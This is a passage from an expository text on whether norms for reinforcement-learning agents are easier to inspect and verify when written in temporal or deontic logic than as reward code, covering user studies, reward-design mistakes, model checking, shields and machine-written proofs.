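The authentication rule that stopped every conversation from starting was easy to read, but its effect was easy to miss. People who call logical rules easy to inspect could mean any of three abilities:

- reading a specification, which means being able to say what it requires;
- predicting which behaviour it allows, including behaviour that nobody had in mind;
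- tracing a verdict, which means finding out why a particular action counted as a violation.

Researchers have seldom tested claims that people can understand logical rules or reward code by inspecting them. For example, *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) lists "greater interpretability" among the advantages of writing norms in logic but does not test this on readers. For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone except their own authors.

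### Predicting what a specification allows

Siu and colleagues ran such a test themselves, using signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and measurements to LTL. In STL, `G[0,20](distance > 1)` means that the distance stays above 1 from step 0 to step 20. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each specification restricted the blue team's plans, and participants chose one of three answers: blue wins with every permitted plan, no plan satisfies the specification, or some permitted plan lets blue lose.

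Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so anyone who chose that answer every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were mostly right about specifications that guaranteed a win but mostly wrong about those that allowed a loss. Missing a possible loss is the more dangerous mistake for norms, because a reviewer who makes it approves rules with a loophole. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

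Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

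In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people judge specifications by having them work through examples. The 55 participants judged whether a specification guaranteed that a blue player would reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. Some only gave an answer. Others first had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification, or one losing route that obeyed it if they thought it was flawed. For some of those who drew routes, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

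Average accuracy was 62% without drawing, 66% with drawing and 67% with drawing and checking. These differences weren't significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people took. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%.

Participants who wrongly approved a flawed specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the restrictions well enough to find good plans but missed the bad plan that the specification also allowed. One participant described the more promising method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for such cases and show them to the reviewer.

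*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes a similar approach to writing formulas. Suppose a user wants a delivery after each pickup. One candidate formula allows two pickups followed by a single delivery, and another doesn't. The software shows the user that sequence and asks whether it is acceptable, so the user can choose between the formulas without reading them.

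Neither STL experiment included a version in code. Much of the difficulty came from having to consider every permitted plan on a map, and people reading a Python function that checked the same restrictions would have to do the same.

### Mistakes in reading and writing formulas

Stating what a formula means is an easier task. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began studying it after two of them heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

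Students on a logic course and researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) took a survey on translating between LTL and English. When translating formulas into English, 57 students gave wrong answers 23% of the time and 29 researchers 15% of the time. Translating English into formulas was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. In a final round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud, and their error rates were 24% when translating into English and 47% when translating into formulas.

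The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out `G` ("always"). The formula `!eat` forbids eating ghosts only in the first step of the game, though it looks like a general ban, which would be `G !eat`. The omission is harder to spot inside a longer formula. `G(eat -> G !pellet)` forbids eating pellets from the moment Pac-Man eats a ghost, whereas `G(eat -> !pellet)` only forbids eating both in the same step.

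Participants had the most trouble reading "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), which presents teaching material based on this research, uses the example of no cookie until the homework is done. In English, a child who skips both the cookie and the homework has kept the rule. In LTL, `!cookie U homework` also requires the homework to be done at some point. Half of the 57 students, nine of the 11, and two researchers missed this kind of requirement. Other participants thought the first condition had to become false when the second became true, which LTL doesn't require.

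The same trap appears in a norm that Kasenberg and colleagues wrote for a care robot. The robot should give care after the patient consents and stop after the patient withdraws consent. Half of the norm reads:

`G(consentGiven -> ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn))`

Taken literally, the formula requires every patient who consents to withdraw consent later. This caused no problem in the simulation, because the patient kept sending both signals at random, so a withdrawal was practically certain over an infinite history. But if a real patient consented and never withdrew, even a perfect robot would fail to satisfy the formula.

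Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, extended the research to LTLf, the version used in restraining bolts. They also asked people to judge whether a single history satisfied a formula. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Logic | Judging one history | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
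| Students in 2023 | LTLf | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students in 2024 | LTLf | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at an LTLf symposium | LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners before a lecture | LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners after a lecture | LTL | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparisons between rows are rough. The researchers also received no refresher on LTLf, and many filled in the survey in 15 minutes at the symposium. But the order of difficulty is the same in every row.

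Some of the LTLf mistakes concern the end of a history. Suppose Pac-Man must stop on the next move after eating a ghost. A violation could be written as `F(eat & !X stop)` or as `F(eat & X !stop)`. These are equivalent in ordinary LTL. In LTLf, any formula that begins with X is false at the last step, because there is no next step. If the game ends on the move when Pac-Man eats a ghost, the first formula is true, which indicates a violation, and the second is false. The symposium group misjudged 21% of questions about whether equivalences of this kind hold in LTLf.

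Familiar words can mislead readers too. Siu and colleagues describe older experiments by Rick Vinter with computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a formula mentioned real-world things, these experts tended to rely on everyday assumptions about them instead of following the logic. Norms contain many such words, so a reader who sees a rule about a "person" may not check whether another rule has excluded scared ghosts.

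Ready-made phrases such as "a never occurs" may reduce these errors, but they don't remove the need for testing. Henkel, Hauff and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language* that people understood the commonly used patterns well, but that designers can't assume a pattern's formal meaning matches how people intuitively read it.

### Experts writing rewards

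People can also read reward code without being able to predict the behavior it will produce. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to write a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

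The participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A correct solution was to give 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from that. However, 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to express the task for some positions of the food and water.

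One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry, even though the table looks like a sensible ranking of how good each situation is. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.5 points a step. If the food is nine steps away, the chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

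Most participants (83%) chose reward numbers by judging how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned the total reward over time, which is what the agent maximizes. Participants had no trouble reading four numbers, but many mispredicted the behaviour those numbers would produce.

Many also chose worse rewards than ones they had already tried. Booth and colleagues used standard algorithms to retrain agents on the rewards of 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least when the food and water were in adjacent corners. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the agent went 138,092 steps without hunger during training with the rejected reward, compared with 1,031 with the submitted one. A reward can therefore work with one algorithm or its settings and fail with another. The vegan Pac-Man's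 penalty could also fail with a different algorithm or settings, because the search that produced it used particular learning algorithms.

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME: Modelling Ethical Values for Value Alignment*, studied hand-written rewards for ethical tasks in which a drone had to bring aid to a disaster area, cross a game reserve without scaring the animals, or deliver a defibrillator. One programmer wrote five reward functions for each task, adjusting the numbers between attempts. The researchers then trained agents with each function on five maps. The results depended heavily on the numbers chosen. In the game reserve, the drone often disturbed animals even though the reward penalised this.

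The alternative in this study was established mathematical models, not logic. For the defibrillator, the reward used a formula for a patient's chance of survival after t minutes:

0.549 × t^(−0.584)

The chance is 55% after one minute, 37% after two and 14% after ten, so an early minute of delay lowers it much more than a later one. A reader can look up where this formula comes from and dispute it, but has no such starting point for disputing a penalty of −50 in a program.

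In the game reserve, agents trained with a model of animal populations caused no disturbance on any map. In the disaster task, agents trained with the modelled reward relieved more total damage than the average for hand-written rewards on four of the five maps, but the best hand-written reward sometimes beat it. For the defibrillator, the best hand-written rewards did as well as the modelled one. Rigley and colleagues also measured success in the disaster and defibrillator tasks with the same models that supplied the rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

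These two studies show that people are bad at choosing rewards by hand, but not that logical rules would help, since a compiled rule may also need a hand-picked penalty. Compiling a rule might still prevent the mistake with the four values, because a person can write a violation formula by describing what counts as a violation, without ranking every situation.

### What a log explains

Tracing a verdict is easier than predicting every outcome, because it concerns a single case, and a theorem prover's log records the steps. Suppose Pac-Man's policy prefers to move north, towards a scared blue ghost. With the rules from earlier, a simplified log would look like this:

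```
vegan:       applies, the blue ghost is a ghost
vegetarian:  does not apply, the ghost is not orange
             → must not eat the blue ghost
north:       applies, the ghost is scared and in range
             → must not move north
```

Someone who disagrees with the verdict can see which step to question. For example, the labelling function may have mislabelled an orange ghost as another colour, or the exception should perhaps cover blue ghosts as well. The normative supervisor produces similar but less readable logs, and a programmer can add similar messages to ordinary code.

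People can still get such explanations wrong. In their later study, Greenman and colleagues showed people a formula and a history that violated it, then asked why the history violated the formula. The symposium group answered incorrectly 22% of the time, and the two groups of LTLf students did so 20% and 4% of the time. The student group with the 20% error rate had to choose from fixed answers, more than one of which could seem right, while the other group wrote their own. The questions used single formulas, and there is little evidence on how well people follow longer proofs with exceptions and priorities.

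Verdicts on individual cases also don't give people an understanding of the whole specification. Participants who used Hurley and colleagues' checking software got a verdict on every route they drew, but they still weren't significantly better at judging whether all permitted routes would win.

A log also explains only the rules' decisions. It shows why they forbade moving north, but not why the policy preferred north, which depends on the Q-values. An empty log is even less informative, because it looks the same whether Pac-Man wins without eating ghosts, avoids every ghost out of caution or hardly moves.

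People have to examine the agent's behaviour to learn about the policy, and logic can help with that too. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to ask questions in LTLf about how a trained agent drove among other cars. They wrote and interpreted the queries well, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" and others ignored extra constraints. This result is more encouraging than those for STL, but describing a pattern of driving is easier than checking that a specification has no loopholes. The answers also show what the agent does in certain situations, but not how its network arrives at those actions.

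### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have given the same norm to some readers as logic and to others as ordinary code. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, came closest. They had 215 computer science students write rules for business processes in LTL, in an event processing language (EPL), or in a set of patterns with English names. A rule that activity 2 must not happen before activity 1 looks roughly like this in the three notations, where W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require its second condition to come true:

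```
Pattern:  activity1 precedes activity2

LTL:      !activity2 W activity1

EPL:      start as temporarily satisfied
          activity1                      ==> permanently satisfied
          not activity1 until activity2  ==> permanently violated
```

The students made the fewest mistakes with the patterns. The more advanced students did about as well with EPL as with the patterns. EPL is more like code than LTL is, because the person writing a rule specifies how each event changes the verdict. However, EPL is a query language, and the experiment tested writing rather than reading. Czepa and colleagues' example of a correct LTL formula for this kind of rule uses U where W is needed, so a process in which neither activity happens counts as a violation.

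Asking people whether a specification is clear can't replace testing whether they understand it. Siu and colleagues' participants preferred the English versions but did no better with them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students gave good ratings to specifications that a language model had written for ordinary programs, but those ratings don't show that the students understood the specifications.

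*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment comparing how well readers understand two formal languages, and the design could be adapted to logic and code. Someone other than the specification's author would write the questions from a plain-English account of what the specification should do. To catch readers who rely on memory or guesswork, one question has no answer in the specification, and one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause. The readers would be software engineers who know neither language and language models from two companies. The designers had not yet run the experiment and planned to fix the protocol before testing anyone.

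For norms, the experiment should present each one as defeasible rules, as an LTLf formula and as Python, and assign readers to a notation at random. The researchers would first have to check that the versions agree. Here is a Python version of the care robot's norm, with `wanted` set to `None` at the start:

```
if consent_given:
    wanted = True
if consent_withdrawn:
    wanted = False
if wanted is not None and gives_care != wanted:
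    points -= r
```

If the patient consents and never withdraws consent, a robot that keeps giving care loses no points under the reward code, but it would break the norm under the published formula, read as LTLf. Readers of the two versions would then be answering questions about different norms, so the formula would need W (weak until) in place of U (until). The versions should also contain the same information about penalties, or none at all.

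The norms should include simple bans, exceptions, deadlines and duties that follow a breach, since each notation probably has its strengths. Readers should describe each norm, look for permitted behaviour that defeats its purpose, and explain a verdict, both with and without a log. Half of the specifications should contain a loophole, and the researchers should score these separately so that people who approve everything don't appear careful. The researchers should also train all readers equally in their notation and record their earlier experience, because many more people have used Python than deontic logic. Hurley and colleagues also suggest testing lawyers and compliance officers, who are used to looking for edge cases.

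If people reading rules found more loopholes than people reading Python, that would be good evidence for the claim about inspection. If people reading rules were only better at explaining verdicts, and only when they had a log, programmers could get much of that benefit by adding logs to their code. An advantage limited to people trained in logic would be less useful, because most people who have to approve an agent's norms lack that training.

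## What can be proved about rules, code and trained agents

Participants in the STL experiments overlooked losing plans because they had to imagine every plan that a specification allowed. Software can search all the allowed plans, which is why advocates of logical rules value verification so highly. But different proofs can establish quite different things. For vegan Pac-Man, someone might prove that the rules about ghosts never contradict one another, that the reward function subtracts 1637 points whenever Pac-Man eats a ghost, or that the trained agent never eats one.

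None of these proofs implies the next. Code can implement consistent rules incorrectly, and agents trained with the correct penalty of 1637 points still occasionally ate a ghost.

### Contradictions and dead rules

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate rules for robots from structured English into classical logic. In their example, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. With longer names for the symbols, the translation is:

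```
asked & dressed                 ->  open
asked & !dressed & !distressed  ->  keep_closed & explain
asked & !dressed & distressed   ->  open
```

Suppose another author adds that the curtains stay closed at night, `night -> keep_closed`. A dressed user who asks at night now gives the robot two incompatible duties. A solver will still report that the rules are consistent, because `open` and `keep_closed` are unrelated symbols until someone adds `!(open & keep_closed)`. Even with that line, the rules are consistent, because consistency requires only one situation in which all of them are true, such as a night when nobody asks. It is more useful to check whether any situation leaves the robot with no way to comply. The duties clash in three of the 16 combinations of asked, dressed, distressed and night.

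A solver can also find rules that have no effect. Suppose someone writing the rules adds "unless there is a fire, in which case the robot opens the curtains" at the end. In this format each exception qualifies the one before it, so the new clause applies only when the user is undressed and highly distressed, and the robot already opens the curtains in that case. The solver can prove that the rules mean the same with and without the clause. If there is a fire and the user is undressed but calm, the robot still gives an explanation instead of opening the curtains. Troquard and colleagues mention two tools that look for conflicting and redundant rules of this kind.

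Software can check equally simple code in the same way, by running a function of four true-or-false inputs on all 16 combinations. However, it can't find conflicts between norms in a chain of `if` and `elif` branches, because the order of the branches has already resolved them, perhaps by accident. The check only works if people have written each norm separately, as a formula or a small function. In a defeasible logic, the night rule wouldn't cause a contradiction either, so the software has to look for opposing rules with no priority between them.

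Checking the rules alone can miss errors. The airline rule that blocked the authentication tools didn't contradict any other rule, so a checker can detect the problem only if it also has a description of the tools.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

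"Sometimes allows Pac-Man to eat a ghost" is such a property. Suppose a checker could always decide it, and consider this filter, where `P` is any program at all:

```
def may_eat(ghost, already_eaten):
    run(P)
    return True
```

The filter allows eating if `P` finishes, and never returns an answer if `P` runs forever. The checker would therefore determine whether `P` finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

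The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. The earlier version of `may_eat` returned `ghost.colour == "orange" and not already_eaten`. With two colours and two values of `already_eaten`, there are four cases, and checking each one proves that only one allows eating. Verification tools avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes failing to reach an answer, asking a person for help, or accepting only programs in a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit.

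The theorem doesn't favour logical notation either. People can write any program in Prolog, so no algorithm can decide the behaviour of every set of Prolog rules. An LTLf formula is easier to analyse because LTLf can express less, and a reward function restricted to a small table of states is just as easy to analyse. Designers who want guaranteed answers need restrictions like these.

### What the code is checked against

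The first reward function with an exception for orange ghosts could go wrong when Pac-Man ate both ghosts in a single move. The program still runs and returns a number when this happens, so nothing looks broken. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

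To catch this bug, a verifier needs the implicit rule stated explicitly, perhaps as "whenever Pac-Man eats the blue ghost, the reward includes the penalty". It can then produce the double meal as a counterexample. This rule is declarative, so anyone who wants verified code must also write a declarative specification, which at first sight settles the dispute in favour of logic.

The argument shows that verification needs a statement about all inputs, but not that the norm has to be in deontic or temporal logic, because the specification can itself be mostly code. For example, a programmer could write a slow but obvious filter that loops over every ghost, and then ask for a proof that the fast filter always gives the same answer. The declarative part of this specification is "for every state and action, the two agree", and everything about ghosts is in Python.

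Writing a formula in a different notation from the code makes its author less likely to repeat the programmer's mistake, but the same mistake can still appear in both. The merchant's violation formula and the matching Python code both penalise the merchant for every step spent at home after dark. A proof that they agree would succeed, but the odd penalty would remain.

### Proofs written by machines

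The stronger objection to code used to be the amount of work needed to verify it. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code behaves exactly as specified. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C, and *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years, or about 435 lines per person per year. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025).

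In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the language model Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many arbitrary inputs to try to crash it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test into a claim that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks.

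The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant, checks every step, so nobody has to read them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates in a proof, because the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

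A reward function is much smaller than these libraries. If one reason for writing norms only in logic was that verifying code took too much work, that reason is now much weaker. A designer can keep the norm in Python, write one statement of what the code should do, and have a model prove that the code does it.

The 239 proofs concern crashes, though, and a reward function can ignore the norm without crashing. Two smaller results from the same project are closer to the kind of proof needed for a norm. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows the semantics of CPython, the usual implementation. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. According to OpenNET, the two agreed on 99.95% of the programs, which leaves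 roughly 850 with different results, all due to known edge cases. The comparison was necessary because the proof depends on someone's description of CPython's semantics.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that the bottleneck has moved to such descriptions. They cite a test in which an AI system had to formalize the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. Similarly, every Pac-Man agent would obey a ban on eating ghosts that are blue and orange at once, because no such ghosts exist. In another study they cite, 89.5% of the formal statements an AI agent produced compiled, but only 60.5% matched the intended meaning.

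When proofs are easy to produce, the work therefore shifts to stating the norm, because people still have to decide what they want. This difficulty is the same for rules and code, and a short formula may well be easier to review. But in this arrangement the formula is used to check the code, and the agent does not have to train on it.

### Training on the statement or on checked code

Suppose a designer has a proof that the merchant's violation formula and a Python reward assign the same penalties to every history. If the agent sees the same memory in both cases, it learns equally well from either, so the choice between them depends on what people have to trust and how often they have to repeat the work.

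Designers who compile formulas into automata have to trust the translator. Researchers could prove it correct once for all formulas, much as the proof of the CompCert compiler shows that each construct translates correctly. Every later norm would then get a correct automaton without a new proof. Hand-written code needs a new proof after each revision, but it can include things that the formula leaves out, such as earnings or a penalty that grows with the length of the delay. Compiling seems better for deadlines and other norms that depend on the past, while a one-line ban leaves little to compile or prove.

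### Model checking a trained agent

Neither kind of proof covers the trained policy. Proofs about the learning algorithm give only conditional guarantees. The guarantee for ordered restraining bolts, for instance, covers policies that are optimal under the calculated penalties, and a neural network may never find one. Some algorithms provably learn to satisfy an LTL formula with the highest possible probability, but Shao calls the existing ones impractical because they need so much experience and because it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the proof depends.

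Another approach is to examine the agent after training. Model checking does this by exploring every state the agent can reach in a model of its environment. Here is a model of Pac-Man with three states: "open" (no scared ghost within reach), "near" (a scared ghost within reach) and "eaten" (Pac-Man has eaten a ghost).

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| open | forage | open (90%) or near (10%) |
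| open | rest | open |
| near | attack | eaten |
| near | retreat | open |
| eaten | any | eaten |

The norm is `G !eaten`, and the trained policy forages in "open" and retreats in "near". The checker starts with the set {open}. Foraging can lead to "near", so the set grows to {open, near}. Retreating leads back to "open", which is already in the set, so the search is complete. The set doesn't contain "eaten", which proves that the policy keeps the norm in every possible game, however long. Running test games could not prove this, no matter how many were run. For a policy that attacks in "near", the checker would find "eaten" and return the path open, near, eaten as a counterexample.

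Suppose the ghosts are faster than the designer thought, and 5% of retreats end with Pac-Man eating the ghost. Over ten encounters, the same policy then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of breaking the norm by eating at least one ghost. The first proof is still correct, but only for a game with slower ghosts. The library proofs similarly depend on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor running a single thread.

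The other difficulty is the number of possible states. The full maze has 97 pellets, each present or gone, so the pellets alone give 2⁹⁷ combinations. To check the policy, software would also have to evaluate the neural network in every state the policy reaches.

### Shields

A shield restricts the actions a network can take, so designers don't have to examine the network itself. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A designer writes a temporal formula for what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. Software combines the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment is assumed to respond with the worst possible outcome. The shield blocks every action after which the environment could force a violation.

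The calculation works backwards from the violation. In the first version of the three-state model, "eaten" is lost, but "near" is safe because retreating always works. The shield therefore blocks only "attack", and Pac-Man can forage freely. The normative supervisor would block "attack" too, but it checks each move against the rules for the current position. A shield looks further ahead, so it could keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where scared ghosts might close in from both sides. Most of the supervised agent's violations occurred in that situation.

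With fast ghosts, retreating might fail, so "near" is also a losing state. Foraging might lead to "near", so the shield blocks it and allows Pac-Man only to rest. This guarantees safety but makes the agent useless.

The model behind a shield can be much simpler than the game. It needs no rewards or probabilities, and for the ban on eating ghosts it can leave out the ordinary pellets. The positions of Pac-Man and two ghosts in a maze of 220 cells give at most 220³ combinations, about 10.6 million. But the model has to include everything that can happen in the game. If ghosts sometimes move two cells at once and the model leaves this out, the shield may let Pac-Man walk into one. Any violation of the formula must also show up after finitely many steps. A shield can enforce "never eat a ghost" but not "eventually clear the maze", because an agent could put off clearing the maze forever without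 any single move breaking the rule.

Designers can switch the shield on during training so the agent learns to plan around it and doesn't get stuck the way Pac-Man did beside the power pellet.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues relaxed the restriction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Their shield calculates how likely each action is to keep the agent safe over a limited number of steps, and blocks an action only if it is much less safe than the safest one available. With fast ghosts, the probability of staying safe over two moves is 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995 for foraging and then retreating if necessary, compared with 1 for resting. A shield that tolerates a difference of 1% therefore lets Pac-Man forage. In "near" it still blocks attacking, which is never safe, and allows retreating, which is safe 95% of the time.

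In exchange, this method needs realistic probabilities for how the ghosts move, and it no longer gives an absolute guarantee. Small risks also add up, so a forager can have a 40% chance of eating a ghost within ten encounters even though the shield approves every move it makes.

### Agents whose reasons are in their code

Model checking is easier when the agent's decisions are explicit. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked with rational agents, which are programs written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. Their examples include unmanned aircraft in emergencies, where every available plan may violate some ethical principle. The programmer ranks the principles, each plan comes with a list of those it would violate, and the agent should choose the least unethical plan.

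A model checker then runs the actual program on every combination of perceptions the designers allow for, and verifies that the agent never picks a plan when a less unethical one is available. The proof needs no model of how aircraft fly, but it assumes that the agent's perceptions are right and that the lists of violated principles are accurate. If the list for a plan omits the danger to people on the runway, the agent can choose that plan and still satisfy the verified property. Errors in symbolic inputs like these affect every method in this section.

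These agents don't learn, and their choices come from a program that a model checker can execute. The result is therefore a proof about code, and the statement proved is written in logic. A learning system could use such a program to choose among plans that a trained component proposes, but the proof would then cover only the choice, not the plans themselves.

### Duties as constraints on learning

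*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the norm out of the reward. The reward describes the agent's mission, a formula specifies which policies are acceptable, and the agent should find the acceptable policy that earns the most reward. The designer has to choose a probability instead of a penalty, because the formulas set requirements such as "with probability at least 0.85, the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". Makarova and Abbas suggest that engineers can derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components, which is a better basis than most penalties have.

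Policy improvement is a standard method that starts with some policy and changes one action at a time as long as the change increases the expected reward. Their version adds a test:

1. Find a first policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In each state, calculate for every action the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes this action now and then follows its current policy.
3. Discard the actions whose probability is below the threshold.
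4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until nothing changes.

The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, with every state, transition probability and reward, and the number of states must be finite. This is more information than a shield needs, and an agent that learns by trial and error usually doesn't have it. If someone estimates the probabilities from data, the guarantee applies to the estimated model.

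Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the method ends with a policy that satisfies the formula and cannot be improved by any single permitted change. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would take several changes at once. In one test, a robot on a grid with six states had to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, and the method got stuck on a policy that was not the best. Adding random changes helped, but even with the best setting, only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

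The claim that the final policy always satisfies the formula has a gap, at least for the algorithm as printed. Suppose the formula requires a 50% chance of clearing the maze without eating a ghost. Whatever Pac-Man does, he fails at the start of half of all games. In the other half he reaches a fork, where the careful route always succeeds and the greedy route earns more but succeeds only half the time. Taking the careful route gives an overall chance of 50%, which satisfies the formula. But the greedy route passes the test in step 3, because its chance of success from the fork is 50%. Since it earns more, the algorithm switches to it, and the overall chance falls to 25%.

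The algorithm mistakenly applies the threshold to each state separately, when the formula is about the whole game. To fix this, the algorithm could recalculate the probability from the starting state after each proposed change and undo any change that lowers it below the threshold. A proof checker such as Rocq would have rejected the published proof's claim that every change preserves compliance.

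## Turning words and observations into symbols

Every logical specification depends on two translations. Someone has to turn a norm in ordinary language into a formula, and some component has to turn raw observations, such as coordinates or camera images, into propositions that are true or false. A rule against harm, for example, has no effect until something decides when harm has occurred. A proof about the formula does not show that either translation is correct.

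### What lies beneath "eat a ghost"

The ban on eating ghosts takes one sentence, but the game has no action called "eat". To connect the norm to the information that the normative supervisor receives at each move, its designers needed several layers of rules:

- a fact for each character's position and for each scared ghost;
- a definition of "in range" for each of Pac-Man's five actions;
- a rule that moving north counts as eating if a scared ghost is in northern range, and similar rules for the other actions;
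- a rule that if eating the ghost is forbidden, then so is the move that counts as eating it.

Ordinary code writes many of these rules afresh at every move, and the prover ends up with as many as 50. The definition of range takes into account that the ghost also moves, so it covers ghosts next to the cell that Pac-Man would enter. In Python it would look like this:

```
def in_range(pacman, step, ghost):
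    x = pacman[0] + step[0]
    y = pacman[1] + step[1]
    return abs(ghost[0] - x) + abs(ghost[1] - y) <= 1
```

The published definition puts the ghost at a distance of 1 from the new cell. A programmer who coded this literally as `== 1` would miss a ghost already in that cell, which is the one Pac-Man is most likely to eat. The `vegan` rule would look the same, and the prover would correctly derive from its facts that the move is allowed.

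The meaning of "eat" also differs between systems. The supervisor counts any move that could lead to eating a ghost as eating, whereas the first Python reward function checked whether Pac-Man had eaten one. If Pac-Man steps towards a scared ghost and it runs away, he has broken the norm under the supervisor's definition but not under the reward function's.

So the rules are less inspectable than claimed. A reader can see which norm is the default, which exception overrides it and what follows from a given set of facts. To find out whether the facts are right, the reader has to study the underlying code, just like someone reading a reward function that calls `ate_ghost`. Writing rules in logic requires users to list the propositions they rely on, which lets people test each one separately, but programmers can get the same benefit by writing small functions with clear names.

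### What "unless" means

The care robot that opens curtains follows rules in a format called SLEEC, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Townsend and colleagues published the method for writing these rules in 2022. Philosophers, lawyers and other experts start from general principles, compare them with what the robot can do, and revise a draft rule until they have resolved the conflicts. The finished rule is an English sentence built around the words "unless" and "in which case".

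To compile such sentences into classical logic, Troquard and colleagues first had to decide what "unless" means. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It is tempting to conclude that Ana doesn't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely from there. The sentence therefore only settles what happens when she isn't in Rome. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they translate "p unless q" as "if not q, then p". The words "in which case r" supply the other half:

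`(!q -> p) & (q -> r)`

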